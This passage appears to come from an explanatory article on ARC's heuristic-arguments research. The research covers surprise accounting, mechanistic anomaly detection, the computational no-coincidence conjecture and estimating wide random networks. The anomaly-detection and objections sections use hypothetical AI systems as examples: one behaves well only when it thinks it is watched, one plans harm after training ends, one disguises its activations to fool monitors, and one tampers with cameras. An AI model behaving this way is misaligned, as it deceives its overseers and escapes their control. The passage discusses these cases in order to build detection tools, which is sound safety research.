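ARC later developed the idea under the name surprise accounting and tried it on a small circuit. The method measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. The circuit always outputs 1. It feeds 8 inputs through two halves made of random-looking AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final gate joins the halves.

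| What we have noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss that came up 1. An OR gate outputs 1 three quarters of the time on random inputs, so noticing that the final gate is an OR cuts the total surprise by more than half. Noticing the NOT gates reduces it by barely more than the bits needed to describe them. But once we also notice that every AND in one half matches an OR in the other, we can see that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top. One of the two is always 1, so the final OR always outputs 1 and no surprise is left.

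In this case ARC knew there was nothing more to find, because it had made the bottom half by copying and negating a random top half. For a real network, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. A lookup table might then be a good enough explanation of a network that has only memorized facts. A later overview from ARC still describes surprise accounting as informal, "with many missing details".

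### Interpretability and formal verification

Christiano and colleagues present heuristic arguments as a third option alongside two existing approaches. Formal verification uses machine-checked proofs, but it may be impossible even for simple properties of small networks. Interpretability research tries to help people understand what a network is doing. Its conclusions are open to revision, like those of a heuristic argument, but some networks may not work in a way people can understand. A formal heuristic argument would be uncertain, but a machine could check it and nobody would need to understand it.

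Christiano told Patel that interpretability also lacks an agreed test of success. Researchers often alter something inside a network and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. This works on small models, but he worries about relying on a vague standard as people automate the work and apply it to larger ones. Copying what human researchers do will work only if a large model breaks down into pieces small enough for people to handle.

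Even so, he likes interpretability and thinks it should get more work than ARC's own project, which he sees as a good bet for a small part of the field. The two approaches overlap. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of a neuron that represents whether a person is in front of a camera. Finding that neuron would be the hard part for both approaches, although ARC's explanation wouldn't need to be short or readable.

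### Checking for the usual reason

The main use ARC has described for these explanations is mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an input when the model's behavior on it doesn't come about for the usual reason, even if that behavior looks normal.

Christiano's example is a model that never stabs anyone in training, but only because it always concludes that it is being watched. We choose to explain why there are no stabbings in the training data. The explanation follows the computation forward from the weights. At some point the network computes whether it is being watched, and if the answer were no, the later steps could lead to a stabbing. So the explanation has to include that the answer is always yes on the training data. It would express this only in numbers, as a function of the activations that has the same value across the training data and that the behavior depends on.

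Later the model receives a new input, and a monitoring program finds that this function has a different value. The program can detect this without anyone telling it what "watched" or "stab" means. The activations alone would look unremarkable, but the explanation for the good behavior no longer holds, so the program raises an alarm even if the output looks normal. The model may be about to misbehave, or it may be behaving well for a new reason.

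ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the same test to a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means extracting information that a model has but doesn't output.) Normally the model predicts that a diamond will stay in the picture because the diamond's atoms stay in place and keep reflecting light the same way. If a robber replaces the diamond with a perfect-looking fake between two frames, the predicted picture is the same, but the usual explanation fails because the atoms have moved.

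Eric Neyman describes the procedure in *Heuristic Arguments*. Researchers find an argument for why the model does well on the training data and note which features of the activations the argument uses. They use only those features to predict how well the model will do on a new input. If the features don't account for the model's success on that input, the program flags it. ARC would then shut the system down and retrain it on that case. It concedes that this may not be enough if even a short shutdown could be disastrous, or if nobody can tell what the right behavior would have been.

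### Missed dangers and false alarms

Patel objected that every new input produces different activations, so there will always be something unusual to find. Christiano thinks this is easy to deal with when new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. An explanation with a trillion numbers that accounts for a trillion examples can't treat each example as a special case, so it should also hold for the next one. When the world has changed, he agrees that every input is an anomaly in some way, but most changes don't affect the explanation. If the explanation depends only on how far the activations point in one particular direction, the monitoring program can ignore changes in other directions.

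Patel also asked about a model that had read about the method and tried to disguise its activations. Christiano replied that such a model must still act differently in training and in use, so something inside it must cause the difference. If the model checks whether it is in training, the check becomes part of the explanation for its good behavior, and the alarm goes off when the result changes. Monitoring has to be frequent but perhaps not constant. If a rebellion would require many AI systems to cooperate, inspecting one decision in a thousand might be enough to catch it.

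These replies assume a nearly complete explanation, which is demanding when the behavior is the absence of harm. A network might never stab anyone because it has no machinery for stabbing, or because a check holds that machinery back. If an analysis missed both the machinery and the check, the model's clean record would look unsurprising, and the analysis would identify nothing to monitor.

This approach could also raise false alarms. One example that Mark Xu, a co-author of the 2022 paper, discussed on Daniel Filan's podcast is a model that plans to kill everyone on day 50, when training has covered only the first 40 days. Xu would catch it by flagging any internal check that always gave the same result in training and now gives a different one. The same rule might flag a harmless model the first time its input contains a date from a new year.

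Xu hopes that a good definition of "mechanism" would allow for harmless novelty. For example, a model that uses the method it learned in training to add larger numbers than it has seen before should not be flagged as anomalous. Filan pointed out that a description of reasoning broad enough to cover every harmless new situation would also count waiting for a chance to take over and then taking it as the same reasoning. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection", and ARC has not resolved it. ARC reported in its 2026 update that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that the work is mostly "on the back burner".

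### Where primes and networks differ

Unlike the primes, a trained network's weights have been adjusted to produce particular behavior. This adjustment creates the kind of correlations that a presumption of independence ignores, so a default estimate that works for a random network may fail for a trained one. ARC makes a similar distinction between models and the outside world. It is willing to learn from samples how often people ask for help with homework, because nothing has optimized that frequency to mislead anyone. But training has optimized a model's weights to produce behavior that looks good to people, and possibly to fool them.

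Christiano answers that independence is only the starting point. A random network does little that needs explaining. Regularities appear gradually during training, and each one then needs an explanation. He concedes that training makes coincidences more common. A network with enough parameters fitted to the data can get a billion answers right without any deeper reason. But if a network with a billion parameters is right on every input of length 1,000, there are far too many inputs for that to be chance.

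Even if an explanation exists, it may be impossible to find in the finished network. In its original account of anomaly detection, ARC argued that the weights alone determine what a model does, so it should be possible to explain any behavior without mentioning training. But cryptographic scrambling could in principle hide a network's structure from any efficient analysis of the finished weights. ARC now plans to record each piece of structure as it appears during training. This approach has no counterpart in number theory, because the primes have no training process.

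The two fields also use uncertain estimates differently. Patel asked whether heuristic arguments could give a probability for the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano said mathematicians already had a simple argument for it. The hypothesis would fail only if the primes had a strange periodic structure, and if they are more or less random, there is no reason to expect one. The hard part was ruling out such a structure, which nobody did until Alpöge's AI-assisted proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Tao described in 2026.

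He expected even less for RSA, an encryption system that relies on large numbers being hard to factor. The heuristic argument would be that RSA is secure unless factoring has some structure that an algorithm could exploit. Ordinary evidence, such as how often people find fast algorithms for problems that once seemed hard, would give a much better estimate.

With a neural network, we want to find the cases the explanation doesn't cover. Patel suggested that these may be the cases in which the model is misaligned. Christiano added that they are harder to test directly. Anyone who thinks they have an algorithm that breaks RSA can run it to check, but it may be impractical or impossible to tell whether a network's output is harmful. In that case, a warning that the usual explanation has failed would be valuable even without a good estimate of the danger.

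This works for the model being watched because the alarm depends on a fact already in the explanation. When heuristic arguments in number theory have failed, it was usually because they left out a fact, such as the identity behind Fermat's cubes. Monitoring the facts in an explanation would not reveal one that it left out.

### Finding the explanation

All of this requires finding the explanation, which ARC hopes will be about as hard as training the network. ARC plans to search for both at once. As training adjusts the weights, a similar procedure would adjust the numbers in the explanation.

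Patel doubted that this could work, because good explanations are often precise and simple, like the laws of physics. A slightly different law explains nothing, so it is hard to reach the right one through small improvements. Christiano sympathized but said the same objection seems to apply to the network itself. Logical reasoning is also rigid, and to whatever extent networks learn it, they do so through small adjustments to their weights. If training can find the reasoning, a similar search may be able to find an explanation for it.

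He also compared networks with ordinary computer programs. When people write code, working out why it is correct takes about as much effort as writing it. Explaining a network looks much harder than training one, but he thinks the two haven't been compared fairly. Training uses an enormous amount of computation, while the search for explanations has mostly meant people looking at neurons. Without a definition of a good explanation, nobody could search for explanations automatically, as training does for networks. He called these reasons "pretty conjectural", and ARC had no experimental evidence for them.

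ARC at first hoped that an explanation would need no more parameters than the model. A random search would then find the explanation at least as quickly as the model, and in a gradual search, each small change to the model would need only a small change to the explanation. But ARC found a counterexample in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The rules can be written in perhaps 200 bits, but explaining one correlation in the grid might require specifying a particular pattern of 250 cells.

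A search through random patterns may also find such patterns. Gliders, small shapes that move diagonally, can make one sensor in the grid fire a fixed time after another. They produce a strong correlation only if the grid is large enough for gliders to appear often by chance, so a random search with the same computing power as the simulation should find them too. This reasoning works for gliders, but ARC knows of no general argument and considers this step the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk.

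ARC suspects that if finding explanations is intractable, alignment has a deeper problem. Even with perfectly labeled examples, it may also be intractable to learn the difference between actions that keep people safe and actions that only make them look safe on camera. ARC had neither a strong argument that this is always possible nor a convincing counterexample.

In 2023 Christiano put the chance of complete success, meaning accurate explanations that work for every use ARC had in mind, at 10 to 20 percent. He thought partial results were more likely. If the project failed, he expected it to be because ARC's requirements for an explanation were incoherent or too hard to meet. He later called the work "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*, the post announcing his return as executive director, and said he was excited about its chances.

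## Testing the idea on circuits and neural networks

ARC's plan assumes that whenever a network does well, there is a reason for it, since otherwise there would be no explanation to find. Christiano and colleagues stated this belief informally in 2022. Gowers's version, which he calls the no-coincidence principle, is that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of π turned out to be 3s instead of the expected 10 percent, mathematicians would expect to find out why, as they did with Chebyshev's bias.

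A claim this loose is hard to test, because anyone can say that an unexplained coincidence has an explanation nobody has found yet. ARC's 2025 post *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives a precise version of the claim for circuits.

### A conjecture about reversible circuits

A reversible circuit gives a different output for every input, so it loses no information. Take one with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and suppose that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 4ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit shuffles its inputs at random, each of them has a 1/2ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so the chance that none does is about

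(1 − 1/2ⁿ)^(4ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, we would expect about a thousand such outputs, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴.

Some circuits do have this property. One simply flips every bit, so that an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. ARC's conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that accounts for it, and that someone could point the structure out briefly. More exactly, there is an efficient checking program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice about it, and meets two requirements:

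- For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short piece of advice makes the checker accept. ("Reasonably short" means polynomial in the size of the circuit.)
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes the checker accept.

The requirement about random circuits is a form of soundness. It rules out a checker that accepts everything, but it is much weaker than the standard for proofs, because the checker may be wrong about some circuits. ARC thinks this is unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. The first n bits then don't affect whether an output is forbidden, so there are 2ⁿ separate chances of a forbidden output instead of 4ⁿ, and the circuit has about a 37 percent chance of avoiding them all by luck. Some circuits of this kind will avoid every forbidden output for no further reason. The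 checker has to accept them because of the untouched bits alone, so it will also accept similar circuits that fail. If the requirement were 100 percent instead of 99 percent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim about the existence of short proofs, which complexity theorists generally doubt.

ARC tried simpler versions before this one, starting with circuits that output 1 on every input. But many kinds of deep random circuit output the same bit on nearly every input, so there is no coincidence to explain, and a checker could succeed without any advice by testing a few inputs. With the reversible circuits, a forbidden output is too rare to find by testing when n is large.

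The principle doesn't cover every coincidence. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, gives the example of possibilities that each take 10 bits to specify and have a 1 percent chance of happening. There are 1,024 of them, so about 10 should happen for no reason. Hilton also says ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if the property turned out to be common among random circuits, since it would no longer be surprising.

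ARC suspects that nobody could prove the conjecture from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true, because there may be no way to rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. A follow-up post, *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, proves that under a plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, which makes it easier to refute if it is false. ARC says a refutation might lead it to stop believing that neural networks are explainable and to change direction. Even if the conjecture is true, it only guarantees that good advice exists, and ARC would still have to find that advice.

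### The matching sampling principle

For years ARC had no way to tell whether its estimates were good enough. In 2025 it adopted a standard anyone can check: the estimates must do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* connects this standard to a way of making AI systems safer, in which one program searches for inputs that would lead a model to do something catastrophic, while training adjusts the model to make catastrophes rarer. Both the search and the training need an estimate of how often catastrophes happen, and sampling is extremely slow when they are rare.

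Suppose the structure of a catastrophe detector shows that it raises an alarm only when three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of an alarm is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling the whole detector would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three chances separately and multiplying them takes only about 3 million. The twin prime estimate multiplies probabilities in the same way.

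Averaging m random runs gives an expected squared error of V/m, where V is the variance of the output. ARC's matching sampling principle is that a deductive estimator can achieve an error at least this small using as much computation as m runs. In the average-case form, the network's weights are random and the estimator needs no explanation of them. The harder form covers any weights, however chosen, but the estimator also receives an explanation about as long as the list of weights. To stop the explanation from just containing the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over randomly chosen questions about the network. The version that matters in practice, "train and explain", also requires a second program to produce the explanation with about as much computation as the training took.

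ARC believes this because of the no-coincidence principle. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, while the default estimate is 50 percent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap, which is far too large to be luck. Several gates might share inputs, and the explanation can include that. Or only ten of the input bits might matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to list those ten bits, and the estimator can check every combination. If it had time to check only 512, it would do only slightly better than sampling, so ARC doesn't expect to beat sampling by much in every case. It expects large gains when a network has a lot of structure.

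One word in the principle, "mechanistic", is still undefined. ARC uses it for estimates that are deductive in this sense. Without that condition, sampling would satisfy the principle. ARC's researchers say they usually agree on which methods count as mechanistic, and they have tested the principle on particular problems.

### Random products

The first of these problems is to estimate, given k random directions in a space with many dimensions, the chance that another random direction lies within 90 degrees of all of them. Each condition holds half the time, so presuming independence gives 1/2ᵏ. But when two of the k directions are close together, a random direction within 90 degrees of one is more likely to be within 90 degrees of the other. If they are 60 degrees apart, the chance of meeting both conditions is 1/3 instead of 1/4.

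ARC's algorithm processes the directions one at a time. It keeps a polynomial that approximates the product of the conditions so far, multiplies it by the next condition, and replaces the result with the best low-degree polynomial approximation. The average of the final polynomial is the estimate. In 2025 ARC reported that the algorithm is competitive with sampling both in theory and in practice. The same approach works for other average products of suitably symmetric random functions. Examples include how often random inputs satisfy a random logic formula and the permanent of a table of random +1s and −1s, which had been difficult to handle in ARC's earlier search for an estimator. ARC had no general solution for directions that favor some parts of the space over others or for directions that training has adjusted.

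### Wide random networks

ARC's most developed result concerns the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a standard type of network made of layers of n neurons each. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and then, in most of ARC's tests, applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The task in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) is to estimate the average output of a network with random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running the network.

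The estimate is for one particular network, whose weights the algorithm can read. Most theory of wide networks fixes the inputs and averages over random weights. Wu and colleagues put a 2025 paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson in this tradition. Dunbar and Aaronson propose wide neural networks as a baseline for the no-coincidence conjecture and study how covariances shrink with depth. The covariances matter for the conjecture because a pattern in a network's outputs is a coincidence only if its outputs on different inputs are nearly unrelated to begin with.

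ARC's algorithm is a form of the cumulant propagation that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. It has four steps:

1. Choose the highest order K of cumulants to track. Start from the inputs, which have variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. Work out the cumulants of the next layer's weighted sums from those of the activations before it.
3. Replace the ReLU with the low-degree polynomial that fits it best for a normal distribution with the neuron's estimated mean and variance. Use the polynomial to calculate the cumulants of the new activations, leaving out the smallest terms.
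4. Repeat until the last layer, and return its estimated averages.

The method is exact for a network with one hidden layer. Each weighted sum in that layer has a normal distribution with mean 0 and some standard deviation σ, so its average after the ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The network's average outputs are weighted sums of these averages. From the second hidden layer on, the sums are only approximately normal, and the higher cumulants measure how far they are from normal.

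Leaving out small terms works well for pairs of different neurons because their covariance is typically around 1/√n, so its square and cube soon become negligible. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink like this, so cutting the series short there leaves an error that extra width can't remove. ARC therefore separately and more accurately handles cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once. When K is odd, it also tracks one summary number from the next order up. Without these two refinements, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* credits the discovery of both refinements to the new goal of beating sampling.

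Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes n²/ε², so the advantage grows with the width n. The proof applies when the target error is small enough and the activation function is a polynomial, which ReLU is not. The experiments used ReLU, and two other common activation functions gave similar results. They covered widths from 4 to 256, depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers, and values of K from 1 to 4. To estimate the true averages, the researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs.

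| Hidden layers (width 256) | Best algorithms against sampling, for equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | Error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Better at first, but worse than sampling at K = 4 |

The algorithms do poorly at small widths, where tracking more cumulants can make them worse. They also become less accurate as depth increases. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, while the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. The comparison also counts arithmetic operations instead of running time. ARC's code is not optimized for speed and often takes longer to run than sampling, though it is still faster with two hidden layers.

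Even so, this is a success for the approach. Treating cumulants beyond a certain order as zero by default is a presumption of independence, and here the researchers proved how much error it causes. But random weights are the easy case, because training has not yet built correlations into them.

### Rare outputs and training

Rare outputs matter more for safety than averages do. Hilton's example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. In 2024, ARC tried several ways to estimate the chance of rare outputs from language models with one to four layers (Hilton, 2025, *Low probability estimation*). One method fitted a normal distribution to part of the model's output and used the tail of that distribution to estimate the probability of a rare output.

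Wu and colleagues tested a similar method against cumulant propagation on random networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256. They made the last hidden layer output 1 when its input was above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output was a probability. The computation that their algorithm used was enough for 5,695 sampling runs. When the probability is below about 1 in 5,695, sampling is worse than always guessing zero, because it usually produces no outputs of 1 and greatly overestimates the probability when it does produce one. Cumulant propagation still had a typical error under 30 percent for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that. It was more accurate than every other method, including the normal fit, until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

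The estimates can also guide training. The researchers trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, adjusting the smaller network's weights to reduce the estimated difference between their outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. One likely reason is that the method's guarantees hold only for random networks, and the imitating network stops being random as it learns. Another is that sampling errors vary from step to step and tend to cancel out, while cumulant propagation can repeat the same error at every step.

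### From random to trained networks

ARC compares its progress to a proof by induction. Every network starts training with random weights, so the result for random networks is part of the base case. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimator's advice after each small change training makes to the weights. ARC expects this step to be much harder.

Cumulant propagation won't be enough for trained networks, because training can make a few high-order cumulants large, and the algorithm would ignore them. In its first serious attempt at this problem, ARC uses a network with one very wide hidden layer and trains only the weights after that layer. The advice is a set of tables of coefficients that describe the network's output as a polynomial in its inputs, and ARC believes it can learn these tables alongside the weights. The estimate is then an infinite sum over ways of combining the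 tables. ARC can approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous, but in 2025 it was still looking for a faster method for layers that are large but not enormous.

A more general proposal is to find a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw, so that methods for random networks would work again. For example, a short program containing the rules of some board games and a learning algorithm could in principle reproduce the game-playing network AlphaZero from a random seed. But running it means repeating the whole training, so ARC suggests that useful advice might be a series of longer programs that run faster and faster. ARC's plan to record structure during training might produce such programs. ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this type, and in its 2026 update it calls continued failure on simple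 examples "a huge red flag".

ARC also has a set of small trained networks called AlgZoo. One has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten. In a 2026 comment under *Returning to ARC*, ARC said that it couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". Another commenter reported calculating the exact accuracy of several AlgZoo models from their weights, using a tool whose code is private.

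Real inputs are also a problem because nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. ARC would use examples to learn about the inputs and deduction to work out what the model does with them. For instance, if we know the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, we can estimate the mean from the examples and then calculate the model's average output. This gives a smaller error than running the model on the same examples and averaging the results. Human language is much further from any known formula, and ARC has spent little time on this problem.

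### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very skeptical of its plans, though ARC recommends his posts to its readers. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) begins with ARC's belief that everything striking has an explanation. Matolcsi tests this belief on the Hadamard conjecture, which is that for every multiple of 4 there is a square table of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues found no simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple explanation. Matolcsi calls this commitment awkward for an alignment plan.

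His main objection concerns facts that a model learns from its data. Nothing deeper in the model explains why "Obama" follows "Barack", so an explanation has to take it as given. But if an explanation may also take as given that the model behaves well when asked, it could miss a model that is only pretending. Requiring deeper explanations everywhere doesn't work either. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory and never find the deception.

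One ARC researcher at first hoped to postpone this problem, then agreed that no realistic application could avoid it. In 2026 ARC gave a bolder answer, which no longer treats any fact about a pure computation as given. For example, ARC should be able to estimate, more accurately than by playing out games, how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. It would take only facts about the outside world from data, and the search should prefer simple facts, such as "Obama follows Barack", to ones like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also no longer plans to decide which behaviors to explain. Its one explanation per network would cover all the structure the model has learned, and the estimator would compute the unstructured details itself.

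This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticized, but ARC acknowledges that it makes the task larger. It also requires separating what a model has learned about the world from how the model reasons, which ARC has not yet tried on a trained network.

Matolcsi also points out that we often explain events by someone's goals. For example, we expect food in a shop because competent people have the job of putting it there. This kind of explanation is dangerous for an AI guarding a diamond, since "it is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" is equally true of an AI that tampers with the cameras. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work. ARC agrees about the second AI and offers no guarantee that an aligned system will build aligned successors. Another difficulty is practical. If ARC has to follow training from the start, it can't explain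 a model that a company has already trained, and the company might have to train it again.

Matolcsi would be extremely impressed by one method that explained several small networks performing different tasks, and says it would give him hope for realistic cases. He puts the chance that the full plan works at about 0 percent. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but also thinks that finding the explanations is more likely than not to be much harder than finding the phenomena. If ARC is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that it will know within 6 to 12 months.
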